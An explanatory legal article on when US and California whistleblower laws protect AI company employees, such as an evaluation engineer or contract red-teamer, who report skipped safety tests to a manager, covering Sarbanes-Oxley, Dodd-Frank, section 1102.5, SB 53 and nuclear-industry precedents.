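# Legal protection for internal AI safety complaints: when a report to a manager counts as whistleblowing

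## What whistleblower laws protect, and whom

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger in an organisation, usually their employer. Whistleblower protection laws forbid the employer to punish that person for the report. Many American statutes protect even a worker who has told only a manager and has not gone to a regulator or a newspaper. An AI engineer who warns her boss that a model is unsafe may therefore have legal protection, depending on where she works, who pays her and exactly what she wrote.

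Protected activity is conduct that a statute forbids an employer to punish a worker for, such as making a certain kind of report. An internal report stays inside the company and may go to a manager, the legal department, a hotline or the board. An external report goes to a regulator, law enforcement, a legislature or the public. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion or other harm an employer does to a worker because of protected activity.

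### A patchwork of statutes

Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason or none, unless a law rules out the particular reason. No federal statute bars private companies from dismissing employees for whistleblowing in general. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a collection of federal statutes for particular industries and subjects, supplemented by state statutes and judge-made rules. The Federal Railroad Safety Act covers railway workers, and the Food Safety Modernization Act covers people who pack, process or transport food. The Occupational Safety and Health Act protects employees in most industries who complain about dangers to workers. Congress has passed nothing comparable for AI, so an engineer who tests models for help with biological weapons has no federal whistleblower law written for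 her industry.

Two federal statutes apply across industries because they concern investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 followed the financial crisis. Both can cover complaints at an AI company, but only those connected with securities law or, under Sarbanes-Oxley, certain kinds of fraud.

State law provides more of the protection. The Institute for Law & AI ranks California Labor Code section 1102.5 as the most important existing whistleblower law for employees of frontier AI companies, since most of those companies have their headquarters in the state. The section, which dates from 1984, protects employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation, whether they report it to a government agency or inside the company. In 2025, a working group appointed by California's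 governor left the section out of the survey of existing whistleblower protections in its draft report on frontier AI. Bullock and Arnold (2025) pointed out the omission in their comments on the draft, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. California added a second statute in September 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which contains whistleblower rules for certain AI safety staff.

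If no statute applies, a dismissed worker can still argue that the dismissal violated a clearly established public policy. Courts in most states recognise some version of this claim, but its limits vary by state and depend heavily on the facts. Even a worker with a good lawyer often cannot predict whether the claim will succeed, so it is unreliable protection for someone deciding whether to raise a concern with a manager.

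### An email, and five things to prove

Suppose an evaluation engineer works in California for a large AI developer. Her job is to test models for dangerous abilities before release. The developer has published a safety framework, the document in which a company sets out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks. She writes to her manager:

> "We are releasing on Friday without the biological-weapons test our published framework promises. I think this is dangerous."

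Three weeks later the company dismisses her. She has contacted no regulator and no journalist, and she has never used the word "whistleblower".

The wording differs from statute to statute, but to win a retaliation claim she would usually have to show five things:

1. Coverage: the statute applies to her employer and to her.
2. Protected activity: her email is the kind of report that the statute protects.
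3. Knowledge: the employer knew about the report, or at least suspected it.
4. A harmful act: the employer did something to her that the statute forbids.
5. A causal link: the employer did it because of the report.

Some of these look easy to show here. Dismissal is clearly a harmful act, and lesser acts also count. The Sarbanes-Oxley provision (18 U.S.C. § 1514A) lists discharge, demotion, suspension, threats, harassment and discrimination "in any other manner" in the terms and conditions of employment. If the company had kept the engineer on but taken her off evaluations and frozen her pay, she could still have had a claim.

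The employer's knowledge of the complaint also looks easy to prove, because the manager received the email. It would be harder to prove if someone else chose whom to dismiss, such as a vice-president working through a list of redundancies. The engineer would then need evidence that the vice-president had heard of her complaint or that the manager had influenced the choice. Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to retaliate because it "believes that the employee disclosed or may disclose information". If the company dismissed her because it feared she would write to the state attorney general next, she would not need to have done so.

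The second element, protected activity, is the hard part. The two sentences in her email mention a broken promise, a date, a missing test and an opinion about danger, but they cite no law. Whether they count as protected activity depends on who received them, what they were about, how well founded her belief was and how clearly she expressed it. Each later section applies one of these requirements to her email.

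Whistleblower laws give an engineer a legal claim if her company fires her for reporting, but they don't prevent the company from firing her. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, she must first file a complaint with the U.S. Department of Labor within a short deadline. If the department has not issued a final decision after 180 days, and the delay is not due to her own bad faith, she can take the case to federal court and have a jury trial. If she wins, she is entitled to her job back with the seniority she would have had, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. The department can order the company to reinstate her provisionally while the dispute continues, which lets her return sooner, though she must still wait for that order.

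A retaliation claim concerns the engineer's job and does not affect the model, which was released on the Friday. Winning it would not oblige the company to run the missing test, and she bears the risk in the meantime. *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), written by two whistleblower lawyers, argues that few workers can afford to risk their livelihood in this way, and that the money a statute lets them recover therefore decides whether they come forward at all.

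Contracts can weaken a worker's position further. Technology companies commonly require staff to sign nondisclosure agreements, and in 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had made departing employees sign broad secrecy and non-disparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the terms. The Institute for Law & AI points out that American law still lets companies ask for such agreements, and that they deter people even where a court might refuse to enforce them. But no agreement can waive a worker's rights and remedies under Sarbanes-Oxley, and a clause that sends future disputes under the act to private arbitration has no effect. Nondisclosure agreements are also less of a problem for the engineer's email, because an agreement not to share confidential information outside the company gives no obvious ground for objecting to a message to her own manager.

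### Which employers, which workers

Coverage comes first because a worker whom a statute doesn't cover has no claim under it, even if she meets every other condition. The table lists the five statutes that an American AI employee is most likely to encounter. "Former workers" in the last column means people whom an employer harms after they have left, for instance by giving a vindictive reference. A worker who is fired because of a report can sue over the dismissal under any of the five if she meets the other conditions.

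| Statute | Which employers | Contractors | Former workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (federal) | Companies with registered securities or a duty to file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC); their consolidated subsidiaries; credit-rating agencies | Employees of a listed company's contractors: yes, within limits. Self-employed individuals: not mentioned | Not mentioned in the statute; Labor Department rules include them |
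| Dodd-Frank Act (federal) | Any employer, but only if the worker has reported a securities violation to the SEC | Unclear: it protects any "whistleblower", but only in the terms of "employment" | Not mentioned |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Private and public employers in California | No, unless the law treats the contractor as an employee | Not mentioned, but a new employer may not punish a report made in an earlier job |
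| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the largest AI models, measured by the computing power used in training | No | Not mentioned |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Private employers | Yes, if they are individuals who are not themselves employers | Yes |

Dodd-Frank's anti-retaliation rule does not cover the example email, because the engineer has not reported to the SEC. In 2018 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that the rule protects only people who have done so.

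SB 53 became narrower on its way through the legislature. The early draft that the Institute for Law & AI analysed would have protected contractors as well as employees. The enacted version protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who tests for biological-weapons risk clearly fits that definition, but a colleague in sales who noticed that one of those tests was missing would not.

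New York has the broadest coverage of the five on this question. An amendment that took effect in 2022 added former employees and individual independent contractors to its statute's definition of employee. A freelance tester in Brooklyn may therefore have a better claim to coverage than one in Oakland who does identical work for the same San Francisco company.

### Which AI developers Sarbanes-Oxley reaches

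Sarbanes-Oxley now applies to two of the three best-known specialised AI companies. Until 2026, the standard advice to staff at specialised AI companies was that the law covered Google and Microsoft but not their own employers.

The statute applies to any company that has registered its shares or other securities under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act, as every company listed on an American exchange must. It also applies to companies that must file reports under section 15(d) of that act, a duty that follows a registered public offering. Since 2010 it has covered any subsidiary or affiliate whose financial information is included in such a company's consolidated accounts. Before then, employees of subsidiaries often had to litigate whether the parent's listing protected them. The change matters in AI because much of the work happens inside subsidiaries. Google DeepMind belongs to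 Alphabet, a listed company, so DeepMind's American staff do not need to show that the subsidiary itself is listed. The in-house AI teams at Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are covered because their employers are listed.

SpaceX joined this group in June 2026, having taken over xAI, the developer of the Grok models, earlier that year. On 20 May it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for a public offering, which raised $75 billion the following month, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The cover page of SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter ending in September shows that its Class A stock is registered under section 12(b) and listed on Nasdaq, so the parent company is covered. An xAI engineer is covered whether her contract is with SpaceX or a subsidiary, as long as the subsidiary's results are included in the group's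 accounts. Accounting rules generally require this for companies the parent controls.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed a registration statement with the SEC and that the statement was not yet effective. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Some parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act apply to a company as soon as it files for an offering, but the whistleblower section requires registered securities or an existing duty to report to the SEC, and a pending registration statement creates neither. An Anthropic employee dismissed in early November therefore could not have relied on the listing, although one dismissed in December could.

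Suppose the engineer wrote the example email two weeks before her employer's listing, and the company discharged her one week after it. The statute forbids a listed company to discharge an employee because of a lawful act she has done, so the natural reading is that it protects her if the company is listed on the day it discharges her. The company would no doubt reply that it was private when she wrote the email. Her reading seems stronger because the statute prohibits the discharge itself, but she would be wise not to rest her whole case on it.

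OpenAI remains outside the protections that depend on registered securities. In June it filed confidential paperwork for an offering (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), but a confidential filing does not register any securities. In September, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quoted the company's chief executive ruling out a listing in 2026.

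An OpenAI employee does have one indirect argument for protection under Sarbanes-Oxley, which also bars retaliation by a "contractor" of a listed company. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this protects the employees of private contractors, but it declined to fix the outer limit of the rule. The plaintiffs worked for private firms that managed the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds had public reporting duties but no employees of their own, so a statute covering only the funds' employees would have protected nobody. OpenAI supplies services to many listed companies, so its staff would qualify on a very broad reading. However, district courts have since tended to require that the complaint relate to the contractor's work for the listed company or to that company's own fraud, and a complaint about OpenAI's own safety testing would rarely do so.

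Without Sarbanes-Oxley coverage, an OpenAI employee in California can still use Section 1102.5, which applies to private companies whether or not their shares are listed and covers reports of violations of federal law, including securities law. Sarbanes-Oxley protects staff at listed companies only when they report fraud or breaches of SEC rules, so even at one of those companies the engineer would have to connect a missing biological-weapons test to fraud or such a breach.

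### Contract red-teamers and the word "employee"

AI developers hire red-teamers to attack a model on purpose and expose dangerous behaviour. Many are outside specialists on short contracts, such as biologists, security researchers and former weapons inspectors. A red-teamer may know as much about a skipped test as any of the developer's permanent staff. Whether section 1102.5 protects her depends on whether she counts as an "employee", a term the California Supreme Court interpreted in a July 2025 case.

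In *Brown v. City of Inglewood*, Justice Jenkins (2025) wrote for a unanimous court that section 1102.5 does not protect elected officials. Wanda Brown, the city's elected treasurer, had accused the mayor of approving an overpayment of about $77,000 to a city contractor. She alleged that the city then shut her out of committees, deactivated her computer and cut her monthly salary from $8,000 to $1,404. The section protects an "employee", and the definition in a neighbouring section includes, "but is not limited to", people employed by various public bodies. Jenkins found that this wording did not settle whether an elected official counts, so he looked at its history. Legislators wrote the definition in 1992 after a building inspector in Pomona reported his supervisor to the police and suffered for it. They had rank-and-file workers in mind, and they left out the references to office-holders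 that appeared in older whistleblower statutes. Jenkins concluded that the phrase "but is not limited to" did not extend the section beyond employees.

*Brown* establishes that a person who is not an employee cannot use the section, however valuable her information. Because the case concerned a politician, it leaves open when a red-teamer counts as an employee. Borkenheim (2025), in *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law*, a note for clients of the employment law firm Littler, told companies that the court had also indicated, in passing, that independent contractors have no protection. That goes further than the opinion, since no contractor was before the court. The opinion comes closest to the point when it quotes a law dictionary that distinguishes an employee from an officer, an agent and an "independent contractor", but adds that the answer depends on the statute and the facts.

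Parts of the opinion help the contractor on that question. Jenkins repeated the general rule that when a statute refers to employees without defining them, courts usually apply the common-law test, which depends mainly on how much the hirer controls the work. He set the test aside for elected officials, because nobody hires or fires them in the ordinary way, but did not rule it out elsewhere. He also described an earlier case in which people who worked for a water agency through outside labour suppliers could count as the agency's employees for pension purposes if they met that test. A red-teamer who comes from a staffing firm but works in the developer's office and takes daily instructions from its managers is in much the same position.

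California also has an "ABC test," which the opinion does not mention. Under Labor Code section 2775, a person who provides services for pay is an employee for the purposes of that code unless the hirer proves three things: the worker is free from its control, the work is outside the usual course of its business, and the worker has an independent trade. An AI developer would struggle to prove the second, since testing its own models before release is part of its usual business. But the test has many exceptions, including one for genuine dealings between two businesses, and a court would have to reconcile it with the separate definition of "employee" that *Brown* interpreted.

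Protection therefore depends largely on how the developer has arranged the work. A biologist with her own consultancy, several clients and full control of her hours is probably outside section 1102.5. The section protects an employee of an independent testing firm against retaliation by that firm, but if the developer cancels the firm's contract because of her warning, the developer can answer that it never employed her. SB 53 does not fill this gap, because it also protects only employees. If the developer has listed shares, the testing firm's employee can try a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley and *Lawson*, but only for retaliation by her own firm or another party the statute names, and only if her complaint was about fraud or SEC rules.

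## Why telling a manager can be enough

The engineer in the example wrote only to her manager. Whether that is enough depends on which recipients a statute covers. American judges once disagreed sharply about this, in a dispute that arose in the 1980s after inspectors at nuclear power plants reported bad work to their superiors and then lost their jobs.

In 1978 Congress added a whistleblower provision to the Energy Reorganization Act, the law that set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The provision protected workers who started a proceeding under the nuclear safety laws, testified in one, or took part "in any other action to carry out the purposes" of those laws. It did not mention reports to an employer. Between June 1984 and December 1985, three federal appeals courts, each setting precedent for its own group of states, ruled on whether the provision covered such reports.

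### Inspectors at three nuclear plants

Charles Atchison inspected welds for Brown & Root, the main contractor at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas. In March 1982 he reported defects in welds he had not been assigned to inspect, and a reinspection later confirmed some of them. That month he also helped map defects in another batch of parts. A senior manager thought the defect count was impossibly high, and Atchison was taken off the team. It turned out that the manager had ordered the wrong inspection standard. In April Atchison drafted a report saying that some of the plant owner's inspectors were unqualified. Brown & Root then dismissed him because, in the senior manager's words, "he refuses to limit his scope of responsibility".

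The Department of Labor, which handles these claims, sided with Atchison. In the Fifth Circuit's *Brown & Root, Inc. v. Donovan* (1984), Judge Grady Jolly overturned the department's order because Atchison had told only the company. The department had argued that "action" meant any conduct. Jolly replied that a general phrase at the end of a list usually refers to things like those already on it, so "any other action" meant something close to a legal proceeding, such as a congressional investigation. If it meant any conduct, Congress would have had no reason to list proceedings first. He also noted that Congress had amended the mine safety law in 1977 to expressly protect a miner's complaint to the mine's operator, but left such language out of the nuclear provision a year later.

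Jolly's view of the provision's purpose supported the same conclusion. Officers of nuclear companies must report safety violations to the government or face civil penalties. He saw the whistleblower provision as a safeguard for when officers kept quiet, meant to protect workers who went to the government themselves.

Six months earlier, the Ninth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems, Inc* (1984). Robert Mackowiak inspected ventilation work at a plant in Richland, Washington, and persistently raised questions. One of his memos warned that staff might be falsifying records. When layoffs came, his employer laid him off before less senior inspectors and blamed his attitude, while admitting that he was good at the job. He had also talked to NRC investigators, but the Labor Department did not base its decision on that. It held that his internal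 complaints were themselves protected activity.

The Ninth Circuit agreed, mainly because of the provision's purpose. Congress had modelled it on the mine safety law, and in 1974 another appeals court had protected a miner who warned only his foreman. NRC rules also required nuclear contractors to give their inspectors enough "authority and organizational freedom" to identify quality problems, and inspectors would have little of either if their employers could dismiss them for what they found.

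James Wells inspected equipment at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas. On 20 June 1983 he reported safety problems, and the same day his superiors told him he was fired for not getting along with his co-workers. He protested, and they gave him a second chance. In August he filed another report, and his supervisor gave him 48 hours to document his qualifications. He missed the deadline and lost his job. He produced the documents within two weeks, but the company refused to take him back, although it had kept other employees whose backgrounds were hard to verify.

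The Tenth Circuit's *Kansas Gas & Electric Company v. Brock* (1985) upheld his claim. The judges thought the text could reasonably be read either way, so they looked at its history, which weakened Jolly's comparison with the mines. A Senate report on the 1977 mining amendment showed that Congress wanted to preserve court decisions that already protected internal complaints under the older wording. The amendment therefore confirmed a protection that already existed under the older wording, which Congress had copied into the nuclear provision. NRC regulations also stated that protection did not depend on a formal proceeding, and the court concluded that the company's reading was "narrow, hyper-technical".

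Jolly probably had the stronger argument about the text, since few people would describe making a report about a weld as taking part in an action, but the Tenth Circuit better explained what Congress was trying to do.

### The 1992 amendment

In October 1992, Congress settled that nuclear workers are protected when they report an alleged violation to their employer. The current statute, *42 U.S.C. § 5851*, begins its list of protected conduct with a worker who "notified his employer of an alleged violation". In a report to the House of Representatives, a committee explained that nuclear safety depends on workers being able to take concerns to their employers or to regulators without fear.

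The amendment did not help everyone. The Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992) concluded that it appeared to reject the Fifth Circuit's position for nuclear cases but left the question open under other laws, such as the Clean Air Act. The amendment also applied only to claims filed after it passed. A later Fifth Circuit opinion describes the case of a man named Macktal, who brought a claim against Brown & Root in the 1980s and got his hearing in 1996. The administrative judge refused to consider his internal complaints, and the department's review board dismissed the case in 1998.

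The engineer at the AI company could not rely on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning alone, because it depended partly on federal rules that made company inspectors part of the regulator's system. The Tenth Circuit called them the NRC's "eyes and ears". No federal agency has given AI evaluators that role. She needs a statute that expressly covers reports to a manager, as both Sarbanes-Oxley and California's section 1102.5 do.

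### The recipient clause of Sarbanes-Oxley

The clause, in *18 U.S.C. § 1514A*, covers information that a worker provides to "a person with supervisory authority over the employee". It also covers reports to anyone else working for the employer who has the authority to "investigate, discover, or terminate misconduct".

"Supervisory authority over the employee" depends on who the employee reports to. The employee's own manager has it, and so does that manager's boss, but the head of an unrelated team does not. The supervisor does not also need the power to investigate or fix anything.

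"Such other person" covers people outside the worker's reporting line. "Working for the employer" seems wider than "employed by" and could include an outside law firm hired to run an internal inquiry. "Authority" suggests a power that goes with the person's role, so a colleague who just likes to dig into problems would not qualify. The powers to investigate, discover and terminate misconduct are joined by "or", so any one of them is enough. A compliance officer can investigate misconduct, and an internal auditor's job is to discover it. An executive who can halt a release may qualify as someone with authority to "terminate" misconduct, even if she never investigates anyone.

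The other recipients on the list are federal regulatory and law enforcement agencies, members of Congress and congressional committees. The list does not include newspapers or state officials. A worker who tells only her manager has therefore chosen a recipient the statute accepts, unlike one who tells only a reporter.

Congress included internal reports because it learned from Enron that a "corporate code of silence" discouraged employees from reporting fraud even inside the company, a finding quoted in the National Law Review. Most federal whistleblower laws also cover internal reports. In 2011 OSHA, the Labor Department agency that investigates retaliation complaints, enforced 21 statutes and described them as covering information that workers give to their employer or to the government.

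### Dodd-Frank and the worker who told only the company

The Dodd-Frank Act is the main exception, as *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* established. Paul Somers, who worked for a company that owns data centres, told senior management that his supervisor had removed internal controls in violation of Sarbanes-Oxley. He alleged that the company fired him for reporting this. According to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis*, he never used the Sarbanes-Oxley complaint procedure. He sued under Dodd-Frank instead, seven months after the alleged retaliation.

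Dodd-Frank forbids retaliation against a "whistleblower", which it defines as someone who gives the SEC information about a breach of securities law in a manner set by SEC rule. Somers had told the SEC nothing. His best argument was that the same section also protects disclosures covered by Sarbanes-Oxley, which include reports to a supervisor. A 2011 SEC rule had adopted that reading, as Covington's *In Digital Realty, the Supreme Court Hands the SEC a Big Loss* (2018) recounts.

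All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Somers. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the definition of "whistleblower" was clear and applied throughout the section, so the SEC could not give the word a second meaning. Congress had used broader wording elsewhere in Dodd-Frank, for workers who report consumer finance violations, and could have done so here. She added that the scheme was meant to get people to report to the SEC. Three justices agreed with the result but relied only on the text.

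Somers and the federal government had warned that the ruling would produce odd results. Auditors and lawyers, for example, often must report internally first. The Court answered that they would be protected if they also reported to the SEC before the employer retaliated. It did not decide what happens to a worker who tells the SEC about one problem and then is fired for telling her manager about another, because Somers's case did not raise the question.

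A worker who reports securities violations only to her company therefore has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, which gives her less time and less money.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Report to a manager only | Protected, if the other conditions are met | Not protected |
| Deadline | 180 days from the retaliation, or from learning of it | Six years from the retaliation, or three years from when she knew or should have known of it, with a limit of ten years |
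| First step | Complaint to the Department of Labor | Lawsuit in federal court |
| Back pay | Once, with interest | Double, with interest |
| Compensation for other losses | Yes, including legal costs | Legal costs only |

If an engineer earning $300,000 a year is out of work for two years, her back pay before interest is $600,000 under Sarbanes-Oxley and $1.2 million under Dodd-Frank. Zuckerman Law, a firm that represents whistleblowers, still considers Sarbanes-Oxley the better statute overall. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a worker has to prove only that her report contributed to the punishment, whereas under Dodd-Frank she must prove that the employer would not have punished her without it. But she has only 180 days to file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. The act covered the kind of internal report Somers made, but Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Limits Whistleblower Protections Under Dodd-Frank* notes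 that he could not use it because he had missed that deadline.

### California's two kinds of internal recipient

Section 1102.5 originally protected reports to fewer recipients than it does now, as the California Supreme Court's *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023) explains. In 1984 the main provision protected only employees who reported to a government or law enforcement agency. In 2003, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, legislators clarified that a public employee who reports to her own agency has reported to the government. They added no equivalent for employees of private companies.

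An amendment that passed in 2013 and took effect in 2014 filled that gap by adding two kinds of internal recipient, "a person with authority over the employee" and a fellow employee with the authority to "investigate, discover, or correct the violation". A guide for employers by CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, lists them separately and labels both as internal complaints. On that reading, a report to a manager counts even if the manager has no power to investigate.

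In April 2014 a bartender at an Orange County nightclub told the owner that he owed her wages for three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. The state's Labor Commissioner sued, but the trial court applied an outdated version of section 1102.5 and rejected the claim under that section because the bartender had complained to her employer and not to a government agency. The California Supreme Court eventually ruled in the commissioner's favour and held that a report counts even if the recipient already knows about the violation.

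California's wording differs from that of Sarbanes-Oxley in ways that could matter at an AI company. California requires the recipient outside the reporting line to be "another employee", which appears to exclude an outside law firm or a hotline contractor. But California's "correct" may be easier to satisfy than Sarbanes-Oxley's "terminate". A colleague who controls the testing schedule could correct a missed test by putting it back on the schedule, even if she has no power over the people who dropped it. SB 53 has its own list of recipients for AI safety staff.

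### The same warning, sent to other people

The example email meets the recipient requirement of both section 1102.5 and Sarbanes-Oxley because the engineer sent it to her manager. This would be less clear at a company where one person runs her project and another handles her pay and reviews. If she had written only to the project lead, she could argue that the lead had authority over her because he or she directed her daily work, and also that the lead had the power to reinstate the test.

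Suppose she had posted the same two sentences in a staff chat channel with 300 members. Neither recipient clause requires a private message, so if her manager or the head of compliance belongs to the channel, she can argue that she gave them the information. The company might respond that neither of them read it, which would also weaken her proof that the company knew about her complaint. A reply from the manager would largely rebut that claim. If the channel contains only other engineers, she has the same difficulty as if she had spoken to one of them.

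An employee who warns only a colleague at the next desk would usually not be protected under either statute, because the colleague has no authority over her and no power to investigate. She could be protected if the colleague's job is to review releases for compliance. She would also have an argument if she asked the colleague to pass the warning to their manager, because Sarbanes-Oxley covers a worker who acts to "cause information to be provided". California's rule against punishing people for what they "may disclose" might also protect her if the manager overheard the warning and fired her to stop her from taking it further.

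A memo to the board is a stronger case than the remark, though the statutes' wording doesn't fit it perfectly. The board as a whole has authority over everyone in the company, so it should count as a recipient under section 1102.5. It can also investigate and end misconduct, as Sarbanes-Oxley requires of a recipient. The company's best objection would be to a memo sent to a single outside director, who is not an employee and may have no individual power over staff. Addressing the memo to the whole board, with a copy to her manager, would avoid the problem.

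The riskiest choice is a message to an outside evaluator, such as a private firm that the developer pays to test its models. Section 1102.5 does not seem to cover the message, because the evaluator is not a government agency, has no authority over the engineer and is not "another employee". Under Sarbanes-Oxley, she could argue that the firm is working for the employer, but a contract to test a model does not obviously include authority to investigate the developer's misconduct. A government testing institute would count as an agency under California law. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, it would have to be a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, and an institute that only tests models may be neither.

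An employee who writes to an outsider also risks a complaint that she broke confidentiality, a risk she doesn't take by writing to her manager. CalChamber points out that section 1102.5 exempts company rules that protect trade secrets, as well as action against employees who break those rules.

### The case for protecting internal reports, and the objection

A manager who hears on Wednesday that a test is missing can run it or postpone Friday's release. A regulator would first have to understand the problem and find out whether it had any power to act. A law that protects only external reports also gives a cautious worker a reason to skip the manager. *Supreme Court Ties SEC's Hands in Whistleblower Case* (Inman, 2018) makes this point about *Digital Realty*. A company won the case, but the ruling hurt companies that want to learn about their own violations before the government does.

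The U.S. Supreme Court was less worried, noting that about 80 percent of the people who had received SEC whistleblower awards had first reported internally, according to Akin Gump. That figure is weak evidence about how workers behave without protection, because it counts only people who eventually went to the SEC, and the SEC's rule had promised protection for internal reports since 2011.

The main objection is that almost any disagreement at work could become a lawsuit. In *Brown & Root*, Jolly asked where protection would stop if it covered an inspector's internal reports. Engineers, architects and, to some degree, everyone else at a plant also make decisions that affect its safety. He feared that a nuclear company could no longer discipline anyone who disagreed with it about safety. Atchison was an awkward example because the administrative judge who ruled for him had also found that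 he lied on his job application and that nothing he said could be believed without corroboration. An AI developer could raise the same worry, since its researchers argue about risk every day.

In *Mackowiak*, the employer complained that it would have to keep "abrasive, insolent, and arrogant" inspectors. The Ninth Circuit replied that the law forbids punishing an inspector for doing the job well but does not excuse everything else he does. The court thought Mackowiak probably had no protection when he put a red tag on an unattended tool store without permission. It sent the case back because the Labor Department had not separated conduct like that from his legitimate safety complaints.

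The Tenth Circuit replied, less convincingly, that the nuclear statute does not protect frivolous complaints, but the subsection it cited instead excludes workers who deliberately cause a safety violation. Congress dealt with weak claims more directly in 1992. The amendment that protected internal reports also required the Labor Department to dismiss a claim at the start unless the worker made an initial showing that the report had contributed to the punishment.

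Courts can also exclude ordinary disputes by looking at what the worker said. In *Sanders v. Energy Northwest* (2016), a nuclear employee had disagreed about how serious a rating an internal safety report should get. The company said it fired him for approving improper travel payments. The Ninth Circuit held, by two votes to one, that his disagreement was not protected activity. The majority called it a "single expression of a difference of opinion" (National Law Review, *9th Circuit Dismisses ERA Whistleblower Retaliation Claim*). According to the law firm Pillsbury (2016), the court found that the disagreement had too little connection to a "concrete, ongoing safety concern".

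This is a better way to limit lawsuits than excluding everyone who told only a manager. A rule based on the recipient would exclude a serious warning to a manager but could protect a petty complaint to a regulator. The worker still takes a risk, though, because she has to write the email before a court decides whether it raised a safety concern or expressed a difference of opinion. Judges can disagree on that question, as they did in *Sanders*.

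## What the complaint must be about: broken law or danger

A complaint made to the right person is protected only if it is also about a subject the statute covers. Some statutes use a violation standard, which protects only reports of a breach of law. Others use a danger standard, which also protects reports of a serious danger to the public, even if no one has broken a law. The difference rarely mattered to the nuclear inspectors because federal rules covered most of what they inspected, so a bad weld, for example, was both dangerous and a violation.

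AI has far fewer rules. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a company whose own tests show that a model can, "with a little jailbreaking", give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. Jailbreaking means getting round a model's safeguards, usually by wording a request cleverly. The company releases the model anyway. Unless the release breaks a law or regulation, section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who reports it, even if the model could harm many people. The institute considers this the most important gap in the California statute, and SB 53 narrows it only for certain safety staff.

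The violation standard is defensible because an employer can look up what the law requires, and a judge can apply it without deciding how much risk society should accept. AI researchers disagree widely about how dangerous their models are, so under a danger standard a developer might face a claim from someone who objected to almost any release. But the violation standard protects workers least where legislators have not yet acted, and in a new industry that may be where the public especially needs to hear from them.

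### The six categories in Sarbanes-Oxley

Sarbanes-Oxley uses a narrow violation standard. It protects a worker only if she reports conduct that she reasonably believes falls into one of six categories. The examples in the table are invented.

| Category | An AI complaint that could fit |
|---|---|
| Mail fraud: a scheme to get money or property by deception, using the post or a courier | The company posts a forged safety certificate to a customer to win a contract |
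| Wire fraud: the same, using electronic communications | The company emails invented test results to a hospital that is buying a diagnostic model |
| Bank fraud | The company gives a bank false figures about a model to get a loan for a data centre |
| Securities fraud | The company tells investors that a model passed a test it never took |
| A violation of any SEC rule or regulation | The company leaves a serious security breach out of a filing that must mention it |
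| A violation of any federal law on fraud against shareholders | Largely the same conduct as securities fraud |

Five of the six categories of violation that Sarbanes-Oxley covers are kinds of fraud. The sixth is violations of SEC rules, many of which concern what a company tells investors. A company that sells a dangerous model and is open about the danger has probably committed none of these violations. An engineer who wants protection under the law therefore usually has to report that the company misled someone, not only that the model is unsafe.

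In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board held that a report of mail, wire or bank fraud can qualify for protection even if shareholders are not the victims. Two employees of a company that ran clinical trials had reported colleagues for recording false trial data. On the Board's view, an engineer who tells her manager about the invented hospital results has reported a listed crime.

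The complaint that most easily qualifies for protection under Sarbanes-Oxley may have nothing to do with a model. After OpenAI's exit agreements became public in 2024, lawyers for current and former employees wrote to the SEC. According to the Institute for Law & AI, they argued that the agreements broke an SEC rule because they made no exception for reports to the SEC about securities violations. Sarbanes-Oxley did not cover OpenAI's staff. But if a worker at a listed developer raises the same objection with her manager, she is reporting a breach of an SEC rule and does not have to show that anyone deceived investors.

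### Safety claims that mislead investors

Karl Wirth was a senior vice president at Salesforce, a listed company that sells business software. In September 2022 Salesforce was about to announce at its annual conference that its customer data platform updated in "real time". Two weeks before the conference, Wirth told a colleague in marketing that the platform would not update in real time for another nine months. Salesforce fired him two days later.

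Wirth sued under Sarbanes-Oxley, and a federal judge in Massachusetts let the claim go ahead in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Salesforce Vice President Advances Retaliation Lawsuit* (2024). Two years later a second judge, Brian Murphy, accepted that a jury could find Wirth's belief reasonable. Berkman (2026) reports in *Federal judge tosses SOX whistleblower retaliation claim* that Murphy thought a reasonable person in Wirth's position could have concluded that the announcement would defraud shareholders, who would base investment decisions on it. Wirth still lost, because Murphy found that Wirth's messages had complained about timelines and had not alerted Salesforce that he was reporting fraud.

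The first half of that ruling is useful to AI staff because if a false claim about how fast a product updates can defraud shareholders, so can a false claim that a model passed a safety test.

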